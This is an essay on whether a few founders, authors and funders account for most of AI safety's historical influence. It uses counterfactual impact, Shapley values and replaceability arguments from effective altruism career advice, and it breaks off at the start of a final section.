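# Whether a few individuals account for most of AI safety's historical influence

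## What the question asks and the history behind it

AI safety is research, policy work and advocacy meant to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Its central technical part is alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Much of the concern is about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. The field was tiny for most of its existence, and its members tend to tell its history through about a dozen people, including a blogger who started the argument, a philosopher who made it respectable, the founders who built the laboratories, and the rich men who funded the work.

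Some insiders think a few individuals made most of the difference. Others think most contributors were replaceable, so that somebody else would have done much the same work, or that influence followed money and personal networks. The answer matters to donors, who can fund a talent search, which tries to identify a few exceptional people and back them heavily, or a broad pipeline of courses, groups and fellowships, which brings in many people with lighter selection.

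### A short chronology

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer of twenty, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. By MIRI's account, its original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to believe that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem. From 2006 he wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, decision theory and AI, and the community site LessWrong grew out of them.

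Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, worked on similar questions inside a university. In a 2003 paper, he popularised the "paperclip maximizer", an imagined AI that converts everything within reach into paperclips because its makers gave it that goal. He opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, the earliest reference point in *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), one author's table of 323 dated events in the field's history. He published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014. In a review, Brundage (2015) wrote that the topic had previously been covered mostly in conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalistic books, and judged Bostrom's treatment clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than any of them.

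This history overlaps with that of the AI companies. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others launched OpenAI in December 2015, and Dario Amodei left it with several colleagues to found Anthropic in 2021. The aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches human understanding, was still eccentric when OpenAI's founders were recruiting. "It's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014," Altman later said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025).

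Large-scale philanthropic funding began at about the same time. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico, which *A genealogy of AI safety* marks as the turning point. The main donor from then on was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. *A genealogy of AI safety* puts its annual spending on technical safety at $1.19 million in 2015, $43.2 million in 2017 and a peak of $81.7 million in 2021, though $30 million of the 2017 figure was a single grant to OpenAI. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given over $14.7 million to MIRI, the old institute, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

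Governments were the last to get involved. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made AI an ordinary political issue, and in 2023 Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park. Public funding overtook philanthropic funding at about then, according to the same table. By that time the field was too large to be a group of friends. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it had the equivalent of 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025.

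### The usual names

Fourteen people turn up in almost every telling.

- Eliezer Yudkowsky: co-founder of MIRI, essayist, and co-author with Nate Soares of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).
- Nick Bostrom: philosopher, founder of the Future of Humanity Institute (which closed in 2024), author of *Superintelligence*.
- Shane Legg: co-founder of DeepMind.
- Demis Hassabis: co-founder and chief executive of DeepMind.
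- Sam Altman: co-founder and chief executive of OpenAI.
- Elon Musk: co-founder and early funder of OpenAI, later founder of its competitor xAI.
- Dario Amodei: a research leader at OpenAI, then co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic.
- Paul Christiano: alignment researcher at OpenAI, founder of the Alignment Research Center, later head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre.
- Stuart Russell: computer scientist at Berkeley who founded its Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016.
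- Holden Karnofsky: co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who steered much of its early giving towards AI.
- Dustin Moskovitz: co-founder of Facebook and, with his wife Cari Tuna, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy.
- Jaan Tallinn: founding engineer of Skype, early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, long-standing donor to safety work.
- Geoffrey Hinton: pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers.
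- Yoshua Bengio: another pioneer of neural networks, in Montreal, who founded the safety non-profit LawZero in 2025.

Richard Ngo is an independent researcher who previously worked on OpenAI's governance team, according to the podcast Manifold. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a thread of informal forum posts, he names eleven "founders" who set up the field's early institutions and ideas before about 2015: Yudkowsky, Michael Vassar, Anna Salamon, Carl Shulman, Scott Alexander, Karnofsky, Bostrom, Robin Hanson, Wei Dai, Legg and Geoff Anders. Only four of them are among the fourteen. His list favours people who wrote and organised, and omits Moskovitz, Tallinn and every laboratory founder except Legg. Christiano appears in a separate group, the "old guard" who joined or supported the founders.

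This list is weak evidence. Ngo himself says that it rests on "fuzzy intuitions gained via gossip and other unreliable sources". His periods also vary. The forum post has four waves of entrants, while his talk *How to change a changing world* divides the history of AI safety and of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that became an important source of the field's money and recruits, into three periods. The list does show whom one well-connected participant thinks of first. *A genealogy of AI safety* rejects this way of telling the history altogether and calls the story of a small group of philosophers too tidy.

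### Four readings of "most of the influence"

Some of the disagreement about these people is over what the claim means rather than over the history. Saying that someone accounts for most of the influence may be a claim about visible output, counterfactual impact, timing, or whether the influence was good or bad.

The easiest way to measure influence is by visible output, such as the fraction of papers, citations, organisations or grants that carry a person's name. The result depends heavily on what is counted. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists just five events for 2005 to 2012, under 2% of its total, and all five are the founding of an organisation. The count leaves out Yudkowsky's blog posts from those years, although many of today's prominent researchers credit his writing with their decision to join the field, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports. It therefore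 makes the early contributions look smaller than they were. The table also dates his institute to 2005, five years late, and the paper warns that recent years look busy partly because their events were collected more thoroughly.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given person or action. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) defines a person's counterfactual impact as the value of the world with them minus its value without them. Journalists make counterfactual claims in passing. For example, The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* credits Bostrom with bringing order to ideas that might otherwise never have survived outside the stranger parts of the internet. Nobody can observe the world without Bostrom, so this claim rests on a judgement about who else was close to the same ideas and had the standing to publish them. Career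 advisers make the same comparison when they ask whether the next applicant would have done the job as well.

A person has a timing effect when they make something happen earlier or later, but it would have happened anyway. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge published an essay on the dangers of superhuman intelligence in 1993, seven years before Yudkowsky's institute existed, so ideas that a field could form around were already available. Someone who thinks a field would eventually have formed without Yudkowsky can still think he mattered a great deal, if the delay would have been long or would have fallen in important years.

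A person's influence can also be large and harmful, and there is some reason to suspect this in AI safety. MIRI began as an attempt to accelerate AI. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, describes how Yudkowsky shaped the investor Peter Thiel's early bets on AI, inspired a co-founder of DeepMind and helped to connect that company with Thiel. Yudkowsky has since written that the launch of OpenAI badly damaged humanity's chances of survival. If he is right about the laboratories, some of what he set in motion was harmful. People who think that AGI was coming anyway, and that founders who worried about it were better than founders who did not, will judge the same events to be beneficial, without disagreeing about how large his influence was.

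Authors also change their positions. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* persuaded many readers that caution was urgent. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a 2026 paper in which he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Judging by the interests of particular people rather than the long-run future of the species, he finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting, and that under many assumptions it is best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. Anyone measuring Bostrom's influence has to decide how to count both works.

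### Dividing the credit

The numbers that follow are illustrations. Nobody has measured the value of any of these contributions.

Suppose an author, a founder and a funder together produce a result worth 100, and the result would be worth nothing if any one of them were missing. Each person's counterfactual impact is then 100, because removing that person while the other two stay would eliminate all of the value. Each figure is correct, but adding them to get the total impact is a mistake, because they sum to 300 and the result is worth only 100.

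The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for the study of cooperative games, gives shares that do add up. Imagine the group assembling one person at a time. Note how much each arrival adds, then average that figure over every order in which the group could have formed. For a group of n people, where v(S) is the value that a subgroup S could produce on its own, person i receives

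φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

with the sum running over every subgroup S that does not contain i. The author, founder and funder can arrive in six orders. Whoever comes last completes the group and adds 100, while the earlier arrivals add nothing. The author comes last in two of the six orders, so the author's Shapley value is 200 divided by 6, or 33.3, and the same holds for the other two.

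When people duplicate each other's work, their counterfactual impact is instead lower than their Shapley value. Sempere's example is the calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at about the same time. If the invention is worth 100 and either man would have sufficed alone, removing one changes nothing, so each has a counterfactual impact of 0. Each has a Shapley value of 50, because whoever comes first adds 100 and each comes first in half of the possible orders. Neither method gives either man the full 100, but removing both would lose all of it, so a claim about "a few individuals" can be true of the group even when it is false of each member.

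Most real cases mix the two patterns. If the author is indispensable and either of two possible funders would do, the author's counterfactual impact is 100 and each funder's is 0. The Shapley values are 66.7 for the author and 16.7 for each funder. Sempere gets the same numbers for an organisation with one post and two equally qualified applicants who have nothing else to do. With n such applicants, the organisation's share is n/(n + 1), because it adds the full value unless it comes first in the random order used to calculate Shapley values. (Sempere's figures for seven applicants, 85.71 for the organisation and 2.38 for each applicant, are those for six. The right ones are 87.5 and about 1.8.) Scarcer contributors get more of the credit, so dividing it for 2005 requires evidence about whether good authors or willing donors were scarcer then.

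The Shapley value also has a drawback, which is that the shares depend on how the parties are counted. If the founder is replaced by two co-founders, both necessary, there are four people with 25 each, and the author's share drops from 33.3 to 25 even though the author did nothing differently. Naming one founder per laboratory and one donor per foundation, as some histories do, is an unstated choice about how to count, and it gives the people named more credit.

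The calculation is different if the founder only made a result arrive sooner. If the result yields 5 units of value a year for twenty years, and without the founder a replacement would have produced it three years later, the founder's impact is three years of value, or 15 out of 100. This assumes that every year matters equally. By the estimates in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a field running three years behind would have had 400 full-time workers in 2025 instead of 1,100. And if safety research has to be ready before a particular system exists, the three years might be worth all 100 units or nothing.

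The same rules apply to harm. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of a dangerous model. The first release does all the damage, which is 10 million units. Each person can truthfully say that the other nine would have done it anyway, so each has a counterfactual impact of 0. The Shapley value assigns each of them 1 million units of the damage. A laboratory founder who says that a less careful rival would have built the technology anyway is relying on counterfactual impact.

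*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" wherever people cooperate. That seems too strong, at least for decisions. Suppose a grantmaker can back either a project worth 60 that another funder is certain to pay for anyway, or a project worth 20 that has no other backer. A simple Shapley calculation credits the grantmaker with 30 for the first project and 20 for the second, so it favors the grant that changes nothing. Counterfactual impact gives 0 and 20, which is a better guide. The Shapley value is better suited to dividing credit for something that has already happened. Arguments about AI safety's founders often shift from dividing credit for the past to deciding whom to fund next.

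In the earlier example of the author, the founder and the funder, whether the author accounts for most of the result depends on the measure. By counterfactual impact, the author accounts for all of it, and by Shapley value, only a third. By visible output, the author accounts for most of it if one counts publications, but not if one counts grants. A historian who knew every fact of the case could defend any of these answers, and would still have to judge whether the result was good.

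## The case that a few people made most of the difference

AI safety has long attracted people who think a small group can change history. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says the field rests on the idea that a few very smart people could save the world, given enough compute, money and brainpower. In a comment on *What just happened?*, Ngo's 2026 retrospective on alignment research, Wei Dai (one of the founders on Ngo's list) says MIRI planned for years to build a self-improving friendly AI with a small team and potentially just one philosopher. Ngo thinks Dai is probably overstating this, and Dai's evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016 is partly second-hand.

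### Pace's three claims

Much of what follows comes from Ngo, who opposes the view. Ben Pace, who helps to run LessWrong, publicly debated him in Berkeley on whether people worried about AI should go into policy work. Ngo then wrote up both positions in *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work*. A crux is a belief that would alter someone's conclusion if it changed. Pace edited the post and endorsed the wording of the cruxes only as "broadly accurate". He did not find time to write a response before LessWrong's moderators promoted the post, and Ngo admits to spending many more words on his own side.

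Pace's first claim is that the impact small groups can have has become much more heavy-tailed since the industrial revolution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a small share of cases makes up a large share of the total. Ngo gives wealth as an example, because the richest people are millions of times further from the median than most people are. Height is not heavy-tailed, since no man is a hundred times as tall as another. If impact resembles wealth, a history of AI safety that covered only typical contributors would miss most of what happened.

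The second claim is that people should put significant effort into learning to use high-variance strategies, which usually fail but occasionally succeed on a huge scale. Pace accepts that most such projects achieve nothing, but he thinks the few that solve an open problem or help people coordinate more than make up for the rest.

This only works if the rare extreme outcomes are mostly good. One commenter on the post disagreed, saying that small groups of passionate people have often changed the world for the worse. Another suggested OpenAI as a possible example.

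A third comment offers a better defence of gambling, based on thresholds. Suppose survival requires a score of 10 and the world is heading for 8. A plan that reliably adds 1 is useless, while a gamble that adds 4 a quarter of the time and subtracts 4 otherwise gives some chance of survival. If the world is heading for 12, the same gamble is reckless. So Pace and Ngo could agree about the odds of every project and still disagree about which to choose, because one is more pessimistic about where the world is heading. A reply objected that thresholds cannot be the full explanation, since raising the probability of survival is good at any starting level.

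Pace's third claim is that AI policy is a poor place to look for big wins, or to learn the mindset that finds them. He holds this claim loosely because he had spent no more than 20 to 30 hours thinking about policy as a career. Ngo answers that governments drove the eradication of smallpox and the development of the internet, and that if any small group deserves credit for the fall in Asian poverty, it is Asian governments and leaders such as Deng Xiaoping and Lee Kuan Yew. The wider view that a few people matter most depends least on this claim, since some of those people could work in government.

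A disagreement about what is holding AI safety back underlies the three claims. Pace thinks a technical solution to alignment is improbable, but that people would probably implement one well if it were found. Ngo thinks a solution is probable, but puts the chance of the careful oversight it would need at perhaps 50-50. If Pace is right, the field needs a rare insight, and the people capable of having it matter far more than anyone else. If Ngo is right, the field needs many competent people inside institutions. Pace therefore wants a narrower and more committed community, and Ngo wants a broader one.

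### Why adding researchers might not help

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, has observed that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack". In his view, each original researcher follows a separate path, and research partners and operational support can speed that person up only a little. If so, recruiting more people would barely shorten the time to a solution.

Elsewhere Soares gives a toy model of how this could happen, in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces and done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, in which every step depends on the one before, so four people would need 25 years to finish them and hiring more would not make it faster. These four researchers, out of 184, do a tenth of the work and determine when all of it is finished.

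Soares thinks the search for the right concepts is the work most likely to form such chains. He compares it to general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thinks would have been hard to achieve without someone retreating for years to rethink the basics. He built the model to argue against research that brings AGI closer, and he says his real picture is more complex. The model also doesn't establish who can do the slow work, since hundreds of people might have been able to start a task that takes 25 years in sequence.

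A commenter objected that researchers on separate paths cover more ground. He compared them to several search algorithms, each guided by its own intuition, which together will find the lowest point in a landscape sooner than one would alone. Adding searchers speeds this up only to a limit, because each needs some minimum time to get anywhere useful. He guessed, as an outsider to the field, that alignment was nowhere near that limit, since in a crowded field even very productive researchers would routinely find that someone had already had their ideas.

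Some invented numbers show what the dispute turns on. Suppose each path needs 20 years of groundwork, followed by a period of luck that averages 10 years, with the same chance of success in every year. A lone researcher can expect to take 30 years. With n researchers on independent paths, the expected time until the first one succeeds is

20 + 10/n

which is 21 years for ten researchers and 20.1 for a hundred. The first ten help somewhat and the next ninety hardly at all, much as Soares fears. Now suppose instead that the groundwork takes 2 years and the luck averages 28. Ten researchers then cut the expected time from 30 years to 4.8. So Soares is right if most of the time goes on unavoidable groundwork, and his critic is right if most of it goes on trying things that turn out not to work. Nobody knows the proportions for alignment.

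The history of other technologies supports the critic, at least as Epoch AI, a research institute, reads it in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Epoch AI treats progress as limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs to research or the means of dividing and coordinating the work, and judges that a lack of inputs has typically been the more important bottleneck. Conceptual work on alignment might be an exception, but Soares would have to show that it is.

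His argument also implies that finding new visionaries, like finding new assistants, would bring the solution little sooner, however many the field found. At most, it shows that whoever is already on the right path matters enormously.

Yudkowsky sets a higher standard than either Pace or Soares. In *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect catastrophe, he writes that a peer of his would have to be able to produce the document from scratch and unprompted. Apparently nobody had, although he had been busy with other things for about five years. He allows that others may have had the knowledge but lacked the ability to write comprehensibly. One reader gave a more ordinary explanation, that few people would have tried to write such a list because doing so was not obviously important. That seems more likely, and the test is less convincing because Yudkowsky, who set it, is the only person who has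 passed it.

### Early choices in a small field

Another argument is that the early members mattered because they were early, and that ordinary people in the same position would have mattered a lot too. When a field consists of a few dozen people, they decide which problem it works on, what the problem is called and how people argue about it. Later recruits learn the field from them, and changing the terms gets harder as more work depends on those terms, an effect economists call path dependence.

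The field has been small. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working to make machine learning more capable, and counted about seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team. The core may still be small. *PSA*, a forum post by two people who work on AI safety, argues that very little of the community's work is directly about aligning superintelligence.

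Being early helps some kinds of work much more than others. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that labour is worth more early on if it corrects a movement's course or increases the labour available later. An extra hour spent building the movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Ord thought it plausible that research on a specific risk was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later, because people see distant problems badly and early research could easily address the wrong risk or solve something that others would have solved anyway. He allowed that some early research might still help to show whether a risk is credible, win academic respect, or keep donors and recruits interested. Like Soares, he said that some research has to start early because it needs a long series of steps, but he was least certain of this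 factor.

If Ord is right, recruiters and agenda-setters deserve the credit, and the early technical results matter mainly because they helped the field choose a direction and grow. *AI safety undervalues founders* likewise claims that founders have multiplier effects on recruiting and training. Its author runs an organisation that does this work, and declares the conflict of interest.

In about 2015 the field began to move from MIRI's abstract theory to experiments on real systems, and *What just happened?* traces this shift mainly through Christiano's writing. Christiano argued that AGI might be "prosaic", built without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, so researchers could do useful work before knowing more about what powerful AI would look like. At OpenAI he and others developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its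 answers and was later used in ChatGPT. Ngo complains that people then extended Christiano's framework until they could use it to justify building AI systems or allying with AI companies for almost any reason.

That looks like path dependence, but the same essay gives reasons to doubt that the outcome depended on Christiano. Amodei was one of the main people formulating the new approach but published little about it. Ngo has the impression that Carl Shulman, another of the eleven people he counts as founders, had similar ideas and didn't set them out publicly until much later. Ngo concentrates on Christiano partly because Christiano left a written record. Without Christiano, the field might have got much the same idea from someone else.

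Some participants make the boldest claim about path dependence, which is that Yudkowsky's circle had a huge counterfactual impact on AI safety's culture by tying the field to rationalism, a movement devoted to reasoning well. Without that tie, they say, people would still have taken up the cause, but the clever and passionate ones would have wasted their efforts, because they would have repeated whatever spreads easily, avoided conflict with their allies and been too panicked to think. One reply is that GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded, and the effective altruists brought good habits of their own. Much of the effect may also come from careful people choosing to join a group that already prized careful thought. Another reply is that most subcultures think they are unusually virtuous, so members should discount their own impressions.

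Ngo's retrospective fits the claim less well, because in it he accuses the alignment community of failing at one of the things its culture was supposed to protect. He writes that its members, himself included, were extremely afraid of criticising powerful people and gave Altman the benefit of the doubt for years. When he reread an old post that questioned the community's attitude to AI companies, he found that he had strongly downvoted it, and he thinks he did so because he was scared of alienating OpenAI.

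Early research programmes do not always last either. *A genealogy of AI safety* follows 18 directions of work and finds that a handful joined the mainstream while several became inactive. The path-dependence argument probably holds better for vocabulary and habits than for research agendas.

### Success without impact

Ngo agrees with Pace that success has become much more unequal since the industrial revolution, but he denies that impact has. If Facebook had not become the leading social network, MySpace would have, and Yahoo would have taken Google's place. The substitutes would probably have been only slightly worse. Network effects and global markets turn a small difference in quality into a huge difference in earnings, so a winner's fortune is a poor measure of what the world would have lost without the winner. Ngo also thinks the winners have less power than they seem to, because competition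 and the need to keep their users' trust constrain them.

One commenter thought this applied more to scientific discoveries than to companies. He argued that a start-up's early design choices attract a particular audience, the company comes to depend on that audience, and no rival can then displace it with a slightly different product. Two equally profitable companies could therefore have very different effects on a billion users. He couldn't think of a convincing example, but tentatively suggested Twitter.

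Ngo then concedes that reducing existential risk looks like an area where a small group is managing to have a large influence, and says he is not entirely sure how to reconcile this with his general view. He tentatively compares the group to famous investors who made fortunes from one insight that suited its time, but who did not necessarily know better than anyone else about other things. A certain personality and a taste for science fiction help someone notice existential risk, but are not much help in founding a successful company. On this reading, the early figures were right about one very important thing, and their record is weak evidence that they would be exceptional at anything else.

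By 2026 he had also found a weakness in the argument from substitutes. He expects that the team behind ChatGPT justified its launch by saying that someone else would otherwise do it. But *What just happened?* points out that the main candidates for "someone else" were other researchers nominally motivated by alignment, who were telling themselves the same thing. As with Newton and Leibniz, it is much easier to argue that the whole circle made most of the difference than that any single member did.

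### What the view predicts

If Soares is right, a line of work should stall when its original researcher leaves, especially early on, because colleagues who could only speed it up a little cannot carry it on. A project that passes smoothly to a deputy is evidence against his view. Late departures are a weaker test, because colleagues may have already adopted the founder's vocabulary and habits and can keep using them.

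If the view is right, the ideas would also have arrived later, or in a worse form, without their authors. Similar arguments from people who had never read Yudkowsky or Bostrom would be evidence against it, and earlier arguments would be stronger evidence.

Finally, if a few people made most of the difference, the founders' beliefs should show in how their firms behaved. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, but interest alone is weak evidence of such an effect. Laboratories whose founders worried about catastrophe should have made sacrifices that their competitors avoided. Ngo's reply to Pace implies instead that firms facing the same competition will behave much alike, whoever founded them.

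## The case that most contributors were replaceable

Years before Ngo's argument about Google and Yahoo, effective altruists applied the same reasoning to individual jobs. The people who did most to popularise this reasoning later retracted much of it.

80,000 Hours is an effective altruism charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers. One of its main ideas when it started was that a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations has not really saved 100 lives, because someone else would probably have taken the job and saved many of the same patients. The blog post *Replaceability* (2012) develops this example with a surgeon who does two life-saving operations a week from the age of 25 to 70, or about 4,000 in all. If she tires of the job and retires at 47, her colleagues work somewhat harder until the hospital hires a replacement, and other surgeons save the 2,000 people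 she would have treated.

80,000 Hours' *Just what is making a difference*, an early post that the charity now marks as out of date, argued that careers with an ethical reputation are so competitive that the runner-up for a job will be almost as good as the winner. It concluded that people without special talents make "almost zero" difference by taking such a job. If that were true of AI safety, a historian could leave out most of the people who have worked in the field and lose very little.

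### Todd's retreat

In 2015 Benjamin Todd, a founder of the charity, withdrew much of this in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. He still thought the surgeon example was a good argument, but he objected that people used it to dismiss the harm they would do in a bad job or the good they would do in a good one. The example shows only that someone's true impact is smaller than their direct impact, not how much smaller, so their true impact may still be large.

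Todd gave several reasons why the reduction might be modest. The employer may not find anyone else at the same salary and may leave the post empty. The person who gets the offer may be much better than the next candidate, and employers often told the charity that hiring was very hard. The runner-up will also do something else, which may be valuable too. Todd concluded that the size of the effect is highly uncertain and that people should either research their particular case or concentrate on firmer considerations, such as how well the job suits them and how much good the organisation does.

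Todd also apologised for 80,000 Hours sometimes presenting a misleadingly simple view, using it as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs, and being slow to correct people who misused it. He worried that the view had put some readers off working at high-impact organisations, including his own.

An example with invented numbers shows how much his corrections matter. Suppose an AI safety organisation has one research post. Ruth, the best candidate, would produce work worth 100 in it, and Omar, the next best, would produce work worth 80. If Ruth turns it down, there is a 30% chance that the post stays unfilled. Her counterfactual impact is then

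100 − 0.7 × 80 = 44

which is less than half of her direct impact but a long way from zero. Now suppose Omar would do other useful work worth 40 if he didn't get the post. Ruth frees him to do it only in the 70% of cases where he would otherwise have taken her place, so this adds 28 and brings her total to 72.

If Ruth is choosing a job, she also has to subtract the value of what she would have done instead. If that alternative is worth 50, taking the post adds only 22. A historian who wants to know what the field would have lost if she had never worked in it should use 72.

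*Altruistic organizations should consider counterfactuals* applies the same subtraction to employers, using MIRI as an example. If MIRI hires someone who would otherwise have worked on unimportant mathematical problems, almost all of that person's work is a gain. If it hires someone who would have done a lot of good elsewhere, the gain is only the difference between the good they do at MIRI and the good they would have done otherwise. Such people are still worth hiring if no one else is suitable or if they are much better than the next candidate. An organisation staffed by committed altruists has therefore added less to the world than its list of achievements suggests.

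### How replaceable is a safety researcher?

Five years later, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020) discussed how to estimate replaceability. Todd divides a person's true impact by their direct impact and calls the result the replaceability factor. Despite its name, the factor is 1 for someone who is not replaceable at all and 0 for someone who is completely replaceable, and Ruth's is 0.72.

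To estimate the factor, Todd would first look at how much an extra worker adds when many people already do the job. Britain has about 100,000 doctors, so one more probably treats less urgent cases than the average doctor. He would then ask whether another willing worker lowers wages enough for employers to hire more people, whether the best workers achieve more than their salaries reflect, and what the displaced candidates do. He guessed that the labour-market effect halves impact on average, which his colleague Arden Koehler said sounded suspiciously convenient. Todd thinks a correction of that size rarely matters much, because people choosing a career usually face much larger uncertainties, such as how much good an organisation does.

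How replaceable a worker is can also depend heavily on the labour market. Todd's example of a highly replaceable worker is a British barrister, because he believes the profession limits its numbers and turns away many willing people. Workers are least replaceable at employers that hire everyone who is good enough. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, gives the example of the trading firm Jane Street, which was expanding as fast as it could find qualified people, so a new recruit there did not take a job from anyone else.

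Todd thought in 2020 that technical AI safety research was close to the Jane Street end. DeepMind, OpenAI and various non-profits had money to spare, and anyone above a certain standard could usually find work. Extra money couldn't quickly produce more such people, because good safety research seems to require caring about the problem. Open Philanthropy's recruitment was similar. More than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs and seemed committed to its mission. It could easily have paid for more staff, but Todd recalled that it gave trials to 12 people and hired only five.

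This counts against the simple form of the replaceability view, at least for capable specialists at that time. It is weaker evidence about everyone else, since Todd also said that recent graduates without particular skills were finding it somewhat harder to get such jobs than in 2016. Koehler pointed out that displaced candidates can do good elsewhere only if there are other good jobs for them. The early field had very few posts, so an unsuccessful applicant may have left it.

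How replaceable a contributor was also depends on how good the runner-up was. In 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds* (2019), Rob Wiblin simulated hiring rounds of different sizes. When he assumed that ability followed a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap between the best two applicants shrank as more people applied and levelled off at about 0.3 standard deviations. When he assumed a log-normal distribution, which is heavy-tailed, the gap grew instead. He concluded that having more applicants could make the top candidate harder to replace.

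However, this is true only of the absolute gap. In a standard log-normal distribution, the best two of ten applicants typically score about 4.7 and 2.7, while the best two of a thousand score about 26 and 19. The gap grows from 2 to 7, but the second-best applicant's score rises from less than 60% of the best applicant's to almost three-quarters. Todd's factor is a proportion, so by his measure the best applicant in the larger pool is easier to replace.

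Wiblin was also very unsure which distribution fits real jobs. He had seen some evidence that output is normally distributed even in complex work such as medicine, though he suspected that academic research is more unequal. Employers also misjudge applicants, which shrinks the true gap between the person they choose and the person they reject. And applicants for a given job may differ less from one another than people in general do, since those with no chance don't apply and the overqualified seek more senior jobs.

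### Comparing with the marginal person

Before Todd's retreat, Paul Christiano (2013) proposed a way round some of these difficulties in rough notes. He considers someone who could either work on a project or take a well-paid job and donate the salary to it. He suggests asking whether this person has a comparative advantage in the work over the marginal person, rather than estimating the chance that somebody else would fill the post. The marginal person is whoever would join the project if it paid a little more.

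Say Ruth would produce work worth 100 a year on the project, and could earn $200,000 elsewhere. The marginal person, Alice, would produce 80 and needs a salary of $100,000. Ruth's outside salary could pay for two people like Alice, who would produce 160, so she should take the well-paid job. If her outside salary were only $110,000, it would pay for 1.1 Alices, or 88, and she should do the work herself. In general, with V for the value of each person's work and S for the salary each could earn elsewhere, Ruth should leave if

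V(Alice) / S(Alice) > V(Ruth) / S(Ruth)

Christiano thinks this question is easier because Ruth and her employer know something about how she compares with others in the same line of work, though somebody still has to judge what Alice would produce. He warns that people who care about a project work harder in ways no manager can monitor. He also warns that someone two-thirds as productive may be worth much less than two-thirds as much, because they need as much training and supervision. He tentatively concluded that effective altruists undervalued direct work.

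Christiano's marginal person on a large project is roughly the worst person already working on it. A later proposal among effective altruists borrows a similar comparison from baseball, where statisticians rate a player against the fringe player a team would call up as a substitute. When someone leaves a field, the reasoning goes, others move up to fill the gap until someone gets in at the bottom who otherwise wouldn't have.

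Suppose there are two posts and three candidates, Ruth, Omar and Priya, whose work would be worth 100, 80 and 50 in either post. With Ruth in the field, she and Omar take the posts and produce 180. Without her, Omar and Priya take them and produce 130. Ruth's impact is 50, her output minus Priya's. Comparing her with Omar, the obvious runner-up, would give only 20.

If this picture is right, the early advice from 80,000 Hours understated what good researchers contribute, even in crowded fields. But the calculation depends on who is placed at the bottom. The substitute for a safety researcher might be the weakest person in alignment, or a far more capable machine learning researcher whom a higher salary would have attracted. The calculation also assumes that people can move between posts, and few could have swapped places with Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

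### Junior researchers and founders

Suppose a junior researcher takes the last of ten places on a research programme with several hundred applicants. In Wiblin's log-normal simulation, the gap between the tenth- and eleventh-best applicants was only a twentieth of the gap between the best two. So if this researcher's work is worth 100, the next applicant's might be worth 98, and there might be a 2% chance that the place would have stayed empty if the researcher had declined it. The researcher's counterfactual impact is then 100 − 0.98 × 98, or about 4. It stays at 4 if the rejected applicant leaves the field, but rises to about 33 if they do other safety work worth 30, with nearly all of that total coming from the rejected applicant's work.

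Someone who starts an organisation that nobody else had planned is in a very different position, because there is no runner-up. Even so, the founder's counterfactual impact can be less than the full value of the organisation's work, because the staff might have done useful work elsewhere. If the organisation's work is worth 100 and its staff would otherwise have produced 60, it has added only 40. In a later article, *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, 80,000 Hours also mentions the risk that a new project prevents someone else from setting up a better version.

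It is also hard to know that nobody else would have done the same work. People vaguely considering starting an institute on AI risk may drop the idea when they hear that one exists, and they rarely leave a record of having considered it.

Most people who have worked on AI safety took jobs that someone else had created and advertised, so most contributors could have been replaceable even if a handful of founders were not. That would be compatible with the view that a few people made most of the difference. The two views conflict only if the founders and authors were replaceable too.

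### Would someone else have had the idea?

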